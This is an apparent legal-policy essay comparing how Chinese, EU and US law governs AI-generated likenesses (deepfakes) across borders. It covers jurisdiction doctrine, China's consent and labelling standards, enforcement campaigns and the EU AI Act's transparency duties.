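# Synthetic likeness across borders: how deepfakes escape the laws of China, the European Union and the United States

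## What a synthetic likeness is and how content can escape a law by crossing a border

A synthetic likeness is an image, video or audio recording, made with artificial intelligence, that imitates the face, body or voice of a real, identifiable person. A deepfake is a synthetic likeness realistic enough to pass as authentic. American statutes and bills tend to use the term "digital replica" for a computer-made imitation of someone's voice or appearance, and *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective* (Ginsburg and Austin, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* (Peng and Lee, 2025) lists the main uses of deepfakes as pornography, political manipulation, commercial exploitation and creative expression. One of its examples is a fabricated video in which the singer Taylor Swift appeared to endorse a cookware giveaway.

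China, the European Union and the United States have been writing their rules on deepfakes in parallel, as Geng (2023) observed in *Comparing "Deepfake" Regulatory Regimes in the United States, the European Union, and China*. Broadly, China requires consent and labels, the EU requires machine-readable marks and disclosure, and in the United States the depicted person can sometimes sue. Each set of rules depends on some link between the case and the territory of the jurisdiction that made it. A clip on the internet can have such links, some of them weak, to half a dozen countries at once.

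Five parties matter in most cases. The person depicted is the one whose face or voice the clip imitates. The provider develops the AI system and puts it on the market. The user makes the clip with that system, the host (a platform or site) stores it and shows it to the public, and the audience watches it. All five can be in different countries. For example, a man in Brazil might use a Chinese company's app to make a clip of a singer in Portugal and post it on an American platform, and most of the people who watch it may be in Spain.

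Lawmakers can put duties on any of these parties except, realistically, the person depicted. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy report, recommends a ban that would cover several parts of the "deepfake supply chain". But some parties are much easier to reach than others. The user is often anonymous. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards or cut off access, whereas nobody can switch off an open-source model once people have downloaded it. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, considers open models a bigger weakness than leaky safeguards on closed ones. Hosts are often large, visible companies, though Louk notes that the legal distinction between sites that generate images and platforms that host them has generally limited the platforms' accountability.

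### Three kinds of jurisdiction, and the facts that trigger them

Lawyers divide a state's authority over a case, its jurisdiction, into three powers. One of these, jurisdiction to prescribe, is the power to make rules about conduct. A state can easily claim this power. *Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) gives the example of the island of Tobago, whose legislature could pass a law that purports to bind the whole world. International law limits the power only loosely. On Goldsmith's reading, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, as well as its own citizens wherever they act, so several states can legitimately regulate the same transaction.

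Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to hear and decide a case. In 2000 the Australian businessman Joseph Gutnick read a story about himself on the *Wall Street Journal*'s website and sued its publisher, Dow Jones, for libel in Australia. Dow Jones objected that its servers were in the United States. According to Kerr (2007) in *Enforcing Law Online*, the Australian High Court ruled that defamation occurs where a person downloads the material, and Dow Jones ended up paying.

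Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience. Also in 2000, a French judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo had assets in France that the authorities could seize, and it took the auctions down. Goldsmith argues that a state can generally enforce its laws only against people who are present or own property on its territory, people against whom it can win a judgment that a foreign court will enforce, and people whom it can extradite, which in Tobago's case is very few people.

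Whether a rule or a court reaches a given clip depends on a connecting factor, the fact that ties a case to a country. Treppoz (2026) explains the European ones in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*. Victims can ordinarily sue where the defendant lives. For a civil wrong, they can also sue where the harmful act happened or where the harm occurred, which on the internet can be every country at once. The European Court of Justice first let the courts in each country of harm award only the damage done there. Its 2011 *eDate* judgment concerned online infringements of personality rights, the civil-law rights that protect a person's image and voice as part of their dignity. Victims of these infringements may now claim all their damage where they have their centre of interests, usually their home country. This EU rule covers defendants who live in the Union. Against an American defendant,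 each member state applies its own rules.

Once a victim has found a court, the judge must still decide which country's law to apply. The EU regulation on the law applicable to civil wrongs excludes personality rights, so each member state uses its own rule. Italian judges look to the victim's nationality. French judges look to the place of the wrong, though a draft French code would have them look to the victim's centre of interests instead. Dinwoodie (2026), in a companion article also titled *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, finds no consensus among American courts in publicity cases, though judges have often relied on the plaintiff's domicile. He suspects they did so partly because of the kind of case that reached them, since many concerned the estates of dead celebrities, where a single governing law is convenient.

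EU lawmakers choose the factors that determine when their regulatory statutes apply. Their digital laws, including the AI Act, apply both to companies established in the Union and to companies elsewhere that target its public. Treppoz sees this as an attempt to stop companies from avoiding the law by moving their establishment. However, an Indian provider selling into Europe may have to obey Indian and European rules that contradict each other.

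### Four situations that the word "escape" covers

People use "escaped the law" to describe at least four different situations, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

Sometimes no law applies. In 2000 a programmer in the Philippines released the "Love Bug" virus, which caused billions of dollars of damage around the world. Prosecutors never charged him because no Philippine law prohibited releasing a virus, and the Philippines extradites people only for acts that both countries treat as crimes. The Philippines had a gap in its law, but to the United States this looked more like a failure of enforcement, since it had an extradition treaty and could not use it. The absence of law therefore has to be established for each country, and even for each statute. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) the US Supreme Court confined the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute that also covers false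 endorsements, to cases where the relevant conduct took place in the United States. Dinwoodie concludes that this test, on its face, would substantially limit use of the Act against a deepfake created abroad, even if it harms a person in America. Claims under state law follow separate rules and might survive.

In other cases a law applies but gives the victim no claim. Some American states limit the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name, image or voice, to commercial settings such as advertising and merchandise. Pornographic deepfakes then fall outside it, as Peng and Lee point out, even when the case never leaves the state. A victim can also be left without a claim because a court has to apply foreign law. Treppoz imagines a fake of Khaby Lame, an influencer who lives in Italy, and supposes that Lame is Senegalese and has no Italian nationality. An Italian court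 could hear his whole claim, but it would have to consult Senegalese law to determine whether he had a personality right. A French newspaper made a similar argument after it printed unauthorised pictures of Farah Diba, the last wife of the Shah of Iran, claiming that Iranian law recognised no personality rights. In 1988 France's highest civil court refused to apply Iranian law because the wrong had taken place in France.

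A law may also apply and give the victim a claim, yet be unenforceable. Treppoz gives the example of a replica of the actress Catherine Deneuve that someone creates in the United States and shows worldwide. Under *eDate*-style jurisdiction and the factor in the draft code, a French judge could apply French law to all of it, award all the damages and order removal everywhere. But Treppoz concedes that this tool "might be quite weak" if an American court has to recognize the order. Public regulation is probably even harder to enforce abroad than private claims. Dinwoodie thinks American courts are unlikely to directly enforce a foreign regulatory statute such as the AI Act, though they sometimes hear claims under foreign intellectual property law. Victims also cannot enforce a claim against an anonymous user, because they do not know whom to sue.

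In all of these situations, the people involved may not have thought about the law. Someone who posts a clip on an American platform because their friends use it benefits from American rules without seeking them out. Jurisdictional arbitrage, in the strict sense, means deliberately placing a person, company, server or act in a particular country to benefit from weaker rules or weaker enforcement there. In 1999 promoters tried to turn Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea six miles from Britain, into a data haven for companies that wanted to avoid regulation. The project failed, in part because nobody would cooperate with companies that based their services there. Arbitrage therefore does not always let a company escape the law. Showing that it happened requires evidence of motive, such as a company moving its servers soon after a rule changes.

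### The argument from the 1990s

Legal scholars debated most of these questions before anyone could make a convincing fake video at home. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that territorial law could not govern the internet. They reasoned that messages travel at the same speed and cost whatever the distance, that an internet address has no necessary connection to a place, and that a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does. If local effects justified local regulation, every state could regulate every site, and a publisher would have to obey all of the world's laws at once. They did not expect filters to help, since a determined user can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They proposed treating cyberspace as a distinct place with its own rules, to which governments should defer unless their vital interests were at stake.

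Froomkin (1996, in print 1997), in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, argued more narrowly that users could evade domestic rules they disliked by communicating under a foreign regime, which made some kinds of rule hard to enforce and left others intact. He thought the threat to income tax, for example, "vastly overstated". His best example of evasion is from Canada, where a judge in July 1993 banned publication of anything about the trial of Karla Homolka, to avoid prejudicing the later trial of her former husband. Within days Canadians had set up an online discussion group that carried foreign press reports. When some universities deleted the group from their servers, their students could still read it on computers abroad. A mailing list then sent the details to Canadians through an anonymous forwarding service in Finland. The authorities prosecuted people who handed out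 photocopies of foreign articles, but apparently nobody who distributed the same material electronically. Froomkin expected the effect on balance to favour openness, but granted that it would also bring untraceable libel and hate speech.

Goldsmith's 1998 article replied to sceptics of territorial law. He argued that cross-border cases online are no harder in principle than an ordinary product liability suit after a car crash, in which the car, the tyres and the drivers may all come from different states. Post's *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* disputed the premise that online activity works just like activity by mail or telephone. The more influential reply to the sceptics was Goldsmith and Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which argued that a government does not need to catch a distant publisher because it can act on local intermediaries such as internet providers, search engines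 and credit card companies. By then commercial services could also identify a user's country with up to 99 percent accuracy, which weakened the objection that a site cannot know whose law it is breaking. States have since gone further in this direction, and *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes six strategies they use to assert control through the internet's physical and technical infrastructure.

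In his review of Goldsmith and Wu's book, Kerr accepted their argument but doubted their sample. They had mostly picked cases that involved corporations or needed only modest compliance, and he found nine others, including the Love Bug, in which the law had failed. He suggested that success depends on whom the law regulates, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead in the technology at the time, and the financial and political burden of enforcement. By these measures, a commercial video app with paying customers is an easy target, while the anonymous maker of a sexual fake is a hard one. The victim of such a fake also needs nearly complete removal, whereas a record company can tolerate a fair amount of piracy.

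Dinwoodie adds a reason to expect more trouble now than in the 1990s. Copyright and trademark law already rested on wide international agreement when the internet arrived, and new treaties and platforms' takedown procedures soon spared courts much of the work. No comparable international norms exist for a person's image or voice.

### Reach or enforcement

Both sides of the old debate can thus be right about different cases, and the practical question is where the laws on synthetic likenesses fail. Their reach may be too short, because the connecting factors don't cover the conduct or the victim has no claim. Regulators and courts would then be turning cases away, and legislators could repair much of the damage by redrafting. Or the laws may reach far enough, but the states behind them cannot compel anyone to comply. The record should then show unpaid fines and ignored orders, and a broader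 statute would only produce more of both. Even Goldsmith, defending the French order against Yahoo in the *Financial Times*, granted that France "can do nothing directly" against offshore content providers with no presence there. It would have to work through French users, internet providers or banks.

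## China's consent and labelling rules for synthetic media

China's rules bind almost everyone who handles a synthetic likeness inside the mainland, but they stop at its border. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content. In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. Later rules build on this text, with measures on generative AI following in August 2023 and measures on labelling in September 2025. The person depicted can also sue under the Civil Code.

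### Providers, technical supporters, users and app stores

"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The term covers chatbots and synthetic music as well as face swaps and cloned voices, so the Deep Synthesis Provisions govern far more than deepfakes.

Most of the duties fall on the service provider, the company that offers the tool to users. It must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone or identity card number, and must not let unverified users publish anything. It must review both users' inputs and the system's outputs, keep a library of features for recognising illegal content, and store logs. It must report any illegal content it finds to the authorities and act against the user, for instance by closing the account. It must also provide a complaints channel, which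 is probably the most useful duty for someone who discovers a fake of themselves. A provider whose tool generates or edits faces or voices must have a security assessment, and one whose service could sway public opinion must file details with the regulator.

Technical supporters, which supply the underlying technology, share providers' duties on training data, security assessment and consent. App stores must check a deep synthesis app's assessment and filings, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Users may not produce or spread illegal content with the tools, and neither users nor providers may use them to make fake news.

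The consent rule in Article 14 is weak. Where a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider and its technical supporters must prompt the user to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use. The article does not require the provider to ask for proof, so a user who means harm can click past the prompt. Real-name registration gives the rule some force, because the provider can tell the authorities who made the clip.

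The Provisions also contain no fines of their own. Article 22 refers to other laws, and allows heavier penalties when the consequences are serious and prosecution when a crime is committed. The final generative AI measures similarly dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan that was in the draft (Library of Congress, 2023). However, officials who find a serious security risk can tell a provider to suspend user registration or other services, and suspension is likely to be the bigger threat to a commercial app.

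### What the labels must contain

The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required a mark on all output and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public, but they gave few details. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, supplied those details. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that the CAC issued the measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data.

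A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the form the labels must take. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes it as the first mandatory national standard on AI, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides an English translation. The visible label on a video must mention both AI and generation or synthesis. It must appear at the edge or corner of the opening frame, stay for at least two seconds, and be at least 5 percent as tall as the shorter side of the picture, or 54 pixels on a 1080-pixel clip. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so trimming the first few seconds can remove the only visible label the standard requires inside the clip. For audio, the provider can use a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

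The implicit label is a field in the file's metadata, the descriptive data in the file header, with "AIGC" in its name. The field holds:

- a value for whether the content is, may be or probably is AI-generated
- the name or code of the service that generated it
- a unique number that this service gave the item
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it
- that platform's own number for the item
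- two reserved fields, one of which the generating service can use to protect the label against tampering

The file keeps only one copy of this label, which names only the latest platform. Yu Yonghe, head of a technical bureau at the CAC, explained in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, that recording every platform along the way would have made tracing easier but raised the platforms' costs. An investigator who opens the file can therefore see where a clip began and where it was last, but not the platforms in between.

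Yu gives a similar reason why the standard makes watermarks, signals embedded in the picture or sound itself, optional. He accepts that the industry regards them as robust, but says many small and medium-sized platforms could not have managed them. Metadata is cheaper but far more fragile. A screen recording, for example, creates a new file without the original's metadata.

### How platforms sort uploads

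When someone uploads a file, the platform must check the metadata for a mark. Article 6 of the Labelling Measures then sets out what the platform must tell viewers, and the standard assigns each result a value for the metadata.

| What the platform finds | Notice next to the post | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A metadata mark | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No mark, but the uploader declares that it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
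| No mark and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that it is AI-generated | 3 |

In the middle row, content whose uploader admits to using AI is labelled only as something that "may be" AI-generated, which is a little odd. The bottom row matters most for harmful fakes, because their makers have good reason to remove the mark and not declare that they used AI. OCPL reads the rule as a duty to detect such content. Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, because of what platforms can manage, and relies on users' declarations and whatever traces the platforms identify. On his reading, a small site that notices nothing has not broken the rule.

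Article 9 also lets a provider supply a file with no visible label if the user asks for one and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the file should still carry the metadata mark. A user who posts the file must declare it as AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool. The exception makes sense for a film studio that doesn't want a caption on every shot, but it also means that a clip with no visible label may still be AI-generated. The Measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or hiding labels, and from supplying tools for doing so.

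### Portrait and voice rights in court

The regulations put duties on companies and users, whereas the Civil Code gives the person depicted a legal claim. *Deepfake technology and the law* (Mendis, Ducato and Ueno, 2025) explains that everyone has this claim, famous or not. Relatives also have some means of protecting the dead. According to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), the portrait right covers making, using, publishing and licensing one's own likeness, the voice has similar protection, and the remedies include injunctions, damages and public apologies.

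The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, decided China's first case on an AI-generated voice in April 2024. A media company had given a voice actor's recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product, and the actor sued. The media company held rights in the recordings, but not permission to have an AI imitate the speaker. The case therefore depended on whether listeners could still identify the speaker, and the court found the timbre clearly recognisable. It awarded the actor 250,000 yuan, about US$35,000.

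A portrait claim can also fail if the public cannot recognise the person in the generated picture, as the same court found in a face-swapping case that Mendis and colleagues describe. The claimant still won because the defendant had unlawfully processed video footage under the Personal Information Protection Law, China's data protection statute. Wanli Cai, a professor whose account the article reports, considers that statute the easier route because the defendant has to prove that it complied, whereas a victim suing under the Civil Code may struggle to prove that an AI system used their face or voice at all. The Beijing Internet Court accepted 113 cases under the Personal Information Protection Law in 2023 and 2024.

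On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for all courts hearing AI disputes. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that making or distributing a recognisable digital replica without consent is an infringement. A service provider is liable if it fails to act in time after being notified of infringing output, and a user is liable for deliberately prompting a system to produce such output. Victims of sexual fakes can ask for an injunction before the case ends if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair. National Business Daily's *Top Court Clarifies Rules for AI Face-Swap and Voice-Imitation Cases* (2026) adds that training on someone's voice without consent infringes their rights if the result is a recognisable imitation. Consumers can also claim punitive damages when a seller uses a fake celebrity to defraud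 them. The guidelines mostly confirm what the Beijing court had already been doing, but should make results more predictable in other cities.

### Where the rules stop

The territorial clauses differ. In Digital Policy Alert's English text, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers the use of the technology to provide internet services "within the territory of the People's Republic of China". The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to the use of generative AI to "provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". They expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Conventus Law concludes that an overseas company serving only users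 outside China does not need to comply.

Chinese apps have many users abroad, and the difference in wording could matter for a company that runs an app from Hangzhou for foreign customers only. The Interim Measures would not apply, because the public it serves is abroad. The Deep Synthesis Provisions might, if providing a service from Chinese territory counts as providing it within the territory. The Labelling Measures do not settle the question, because Article 2 refers back to the providers covered by the earlier rules.

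None of these clauses depends on who appears in the clip. If a foreign service clones a Chinese singer's voice for foreign users, it breaks none of the three sets of rules, and the singer can only bring a private claim against a company that may have no assets in China.

### Blocking at the network border

Article 20 of the Interim Measures gives China an unusual way to deal with foreign services that reach its public. When a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies, which are to "employ technical measures and other necessary measures to address it". The article does not mention blocking, but the consultancy Asia Growth Partners interprets it to mean that, and it is hard to see what else it could mean when the company has no Chinese office.

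Internet traffic enters mainland China through a limited number of international gateways that state-owned carriers operate. Filtering equipment there, which outsiders call the Great Firewall, can return a false address when a user looks up a banned site, discard data on its way to a blocked address, or cut a connection when the opening request names a banned domain. Encryption usually hides which page the user wants but not which site, so the authorities tend to block a whole service instead of one clip. Blocking is therefore a crude remedy for a single fake, but the threat of it gives any company that wants Chinese customers a strong incentive to comply with Chinese rules.

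Goldsmith and Wu argue that a government can work through local intermediaries. Their argument applies especially well here because the CAC needs neither a foreign court nor the provider's cooperation. Users can get around the filters with a virtual private network, as Johnson and Post expected, but the policy only has to discourage most people. If someone copies a foreign clip onto Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the platform has to check and label it like any other upload.

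Regulators may soon have a broader basis for this. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) published a revised draft of the general measures on internet information services, with comments due by 2 August. Like the existing rules, the draft applies to services within the mainland. But Article 7 would also have the state monitor and deal with unlawful activity that uses services inside or outside China and harms the country's security, the public interest or its citizens' rights. Other articles would require every service operating in the mainland to have approval and forbid access providers from connecting unapproved services.

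These measures affect only what people in China can see, so a blocked fake stays online for everyone else. That may be enough for a rumour about a Chinese bank, but it does much less for a woman in Shanghai whose face appears in a sexual video on a foreign site, particularly if her friends or employer are abroad.

### Compliance and enforcement

Yu reported that four months after the labelling rules took effect, the main generation services, including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen, had labelled more than 150 billion items, while platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo had put notices on more than 220 million. The larger total includes text, and much of what people generate never goes online, so the gap alone is not evidence of evasion. In a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, a month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed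 more labels and 60 percent thought they helped. These are the authorities' own preliminary figures. Yu does not give the share of AI clips posted without a label, which would be a better test of the system.

The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. In the first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, such as websites, apps and agents, and 26,000 accounts, and removed more than six million pieces of content, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *China's Cyberspace Regulator Tackles AI Misuse* (2026). In the second phase, they had removed a further 5.61 million pieces by early September and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC's published examples included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures. Platforms expanded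 the databases they use to detect manipulated faces and cloned voices, and the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps that were already on sale.

The numbers are large, but the totals also cover false information, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors, as well as impersonation. They are good evidence that the state can make domestic companies act on a huge scale, though it is much harder to tell from them how a private person who complained about a fake would fare.

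Police also pursue individual users. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes some of the 14 cases the police ministry published in August. A man in Henan posted an AI-made video of a car crash on Douyin, and a man in Guangxi made fakes of a crash and of a company's head to attract followers. A third man claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-made. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. The police presented the cases as protection for businesses, and any protection of the executive shown in the fake seems to have been incidental.

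### Rules on digital humans and AI companions

In April 2026 the authorities published draft measures on digital virtual humans, which are computer-made figures that look and behave like people, such as virtual presenters and customer service agents. *Building a Healthy Governance Ecosystem* (Chen, 2026) describes the draft's ban on modelling a figure on a specific person's face or voice without that person's consent. This would be stricter than the prompt required by the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The draft divides responsibility among technical supporters, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content. Between the provider and the user, whoever actually controls the figure is ultimately responsible. The measures were still a draft in early August, when Chen, a law professor at Nankai University, urged the government to bring them into force soon.

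Separate measures on AI companions and similar services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Providers must label the output and remind users that they are not dealing with a person. The measures use the same territorial test as the Interim Measures, which suggests that regulators now prefer to apply rules according to where the audience is.

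### The censorship objection

Critics see these rules as an extension of China's control over speech, and the texts contain much to support that view. Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to follow "the correct political direction", and Article 6 prohibits uses that harm the image of the nation. The Interim Measures also require services to uphold the Core Socialist Values and ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. Neither text exempts satire or art, whereas the EU's AI Act relaxes its disclosure duty for evidently satirical and artistic works, according to DLA Piper. A comic deepfake of a Chinese leader could therefore be illegal even if it were correctly labelled.

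Explanations of the purpose differ. Yu cites disinformation, deepfake fraud and the loss of public trust in what people see online. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted in Geopolitechs' *China’s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says the labels should limit false and harmful information as far as possible without spoiling the user's experience. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told Xinhua that the law cannot expect all consumers to become experts at spotting deception.

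A label alone does not silence anyone, and voters in a democracy could reasonably want the same one. The objection is stronger against labels combined with logs and real-name registration. An item's metadata includes the name of the service that made it and a production number. If the service's logs link that number to an account, they also link it to a verified identity. This is close to ideal for the victim of an anonymous sexual fake, but it also removes the anonymity that protects someone who mocks an official.

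How much this matters depends on what the authorities treat as harmful, which they interpret broadly. In June 2026, new rules against rumours and cyberbullying banned 11 kinds of online activity. Zheng (2026) reported in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* that the police had just punished two people for trolling a village official over a pair of "gold" earrings.

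## The EU AI Act's marking and disclosure duties

The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the Union, aims to let people know when what they see or hear is artificial. Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark on what the system produces. It also requires the deployer, who uses the system professionally, to tell the audience when content is a deepfake. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Union has no general rule that people must consent before someone imitates their face or voice.

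The article is brief, and most of the detail comes from two documents published in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) became final on 20 July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The other document is a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in June.

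### What counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, made or altered with AI, that resembles existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. This covers much more than synthetic likenesses, since a fake photograph of a flooded street or a flattering AI picture of a sofa in an advertisement can qualify. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so that a realistic video of an invented person is also a deepfake. That reading goes beyond the word's ordinary meaning, and a court might disagree with it, but it does not affect clips that imitate real people.

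A clip can be a deepfake even if the likeness is imperfect and nobody meant to deceive. The test is whether the foreseeable audience, which may include children or elderly people who are easier to fool, could take it for real. A cloned voice of a podcast's regular presenter meets this test, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Cinema audiences expect special effects, so a computer-made background in a film is usually not a deepfake, though a digital replica of a dead actor probably is.

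### The provider's mark

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers all synthetic audio, images, video and text, whether or not the result is a deepfake. It does not cover standard editing, such as removing red-eye from a photograph, but swapping a face or synthesising speech in a particular person's voice goes well beyond that. The provider must mark the output and make sure people can detect the mark.

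The Act requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. In the guidelines, reliability means distinguishing the system's output from other content under normal conditions, and robustness means being able to do so even after common alterations or a deliberate attack. Interoperability means detection works across different companies' systems. A provider can take cost and the generally accepted state of the art into account, and does not have to use experimental techniques. But feasibility is an objective test, so a lack of staff does not excuse a small company.

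The provider may use one technique or several, including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin and logs of what the system has generated. The European Commission accepts less robust metadata marks on their own only in narrow, low-risk cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle, so a public video generator would normally need more than metadata. Faegre Drinker reports that the code of practice also generally asks for "multilayered" marking, which combines techniques so that one mark can remain if another is lost. A Chinese app that relies on metadata alone, as China's domestic standard allows, may therefore fall short of EU requirements.

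The duty also covers detection. For every kind of mark it uses, a provider must make sure that people who may come across the content can check it and read the result. The Commission wants providers to rely on public, industry-standard detectors that ideally run on the user's own device. Where no standard exists yet, as with watermarks, a provider may offer its own tool for now, as long as it works with other companies' tools. The Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when somebody decides to check, so a viewer who never checks learns nothing from the provider's mark.

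The European mark also carries less information about the user than the Chinese one. Data protection law applies to it, and the Commission considers that, when marking and detecting content, providers should not process information about who created it. This protects anonymous users, but it also means the mark will not help a victim find out who made a fake.

Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, because the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have found it adequate. Authorities can also treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods work. The Commission expects them to compare those methods with the code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

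### The deployer's disclosure

Under Article 50(4), a deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The audience has to be able to see or hear the disclosure without using a tool, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The disclosure must come no later than a person's first encounter with the content. If people are likely to start watching partway through, the European Commission wants further labels later in the video where possible. The Chinese standard makes these later labels optional. A notice in the terms of use does not count as disclosure. The EU has also designed icons that deployers may use.

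The duty is lighter for deepfakes that form part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in the opening credits of a film. The Commission's example of evident satire is an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to ridicule a policy. The ordinary rule applies to a clip whose satirical nature is unclear or that mixes creative and informative elements. It probably also applies to most advertisements, although a few may be evidently creative.

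The Act's disclosure duty applies to deployers, defined as professional users, so it does not cover individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The Commission's examples of private use include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. A teenager who posts a fake of a classmate therefore does not have to label it under the Act, though other laws may well apply. Someone who regularly earns money from their clips counts as a professional. An unpaid partisan who fakes a candidate's speech is harder to classify, because the activity is non-professional but arguably not "purely personal".

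The second group is hosts. A platform that only shows other people's clips is not a deployer, and the Commission encourages but does not require it to preserve marks and help viewers recognise AI content. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no equivalent of China's requirement that platforms check every upload for a mark. Because of these two gaps, the Act does not cover the most common way a private person's fake reaches the public.

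### Dates, fines and supervisors

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to begin marking. An amending regulation gave them the extra time, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces its negotiation. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027 and the Parliament 2 November 2026. Deployers got no delay, so for four months an advertising agency had to label its deepfakes even if its software did not yet mark them. Nobody has to retroactively label deepfakes made before 2 August.

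A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the amending regulation extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. This is sensible for a European start-up that makes an honest mistake, but a small foreign app, the kind least likely to comply, also faces only a modest penalty.

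According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The Commission acknowledged that enforcement would also depend on member states designating national authorities and giving them enough resources.

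### How far the Act reaches

Article 2 contains three connecting factors, and they work differently for providers and deployers.

The first is establishment. The Act covers a deployer established or located in the Union wherever its audience is, so a Spanish studio must label a deepfake made only for viewers in Mexico. Establishment does not bring providers under the Act. They come under it by putting a system on the Union market or into service there. On the wording of the article, a French company that sells a voice cloner only in Brazil seems to have no duty to mark the output.

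Most foreign companies that fall under the Act do so because they place a system on the Union market. This rule applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not the product is free. A company in Singapore that offers an image generator to European consumers under its own name has the same marking duty as one in Berlin. A firm that retrains another company's system and launches it under its own brand also becomes a provider.

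The Act can also apply to foreign providers and deployers with no European customers if their system's output is used in the Union. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits this to output "intended to be used" in the Union. Without that limit, the rule would cover almost every AI company, since somebody in Europe will eventually watch a clip from any popular generator. The European Commission therefore says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further down the chain should not by itself bring in a foreign provider that keeps its system out of the Union. If someone copies a clip from a generator available only in Brazil onto a German forum, the provider does not become subject to the marking duty, although authorities may still treat the clip as non-compliant.

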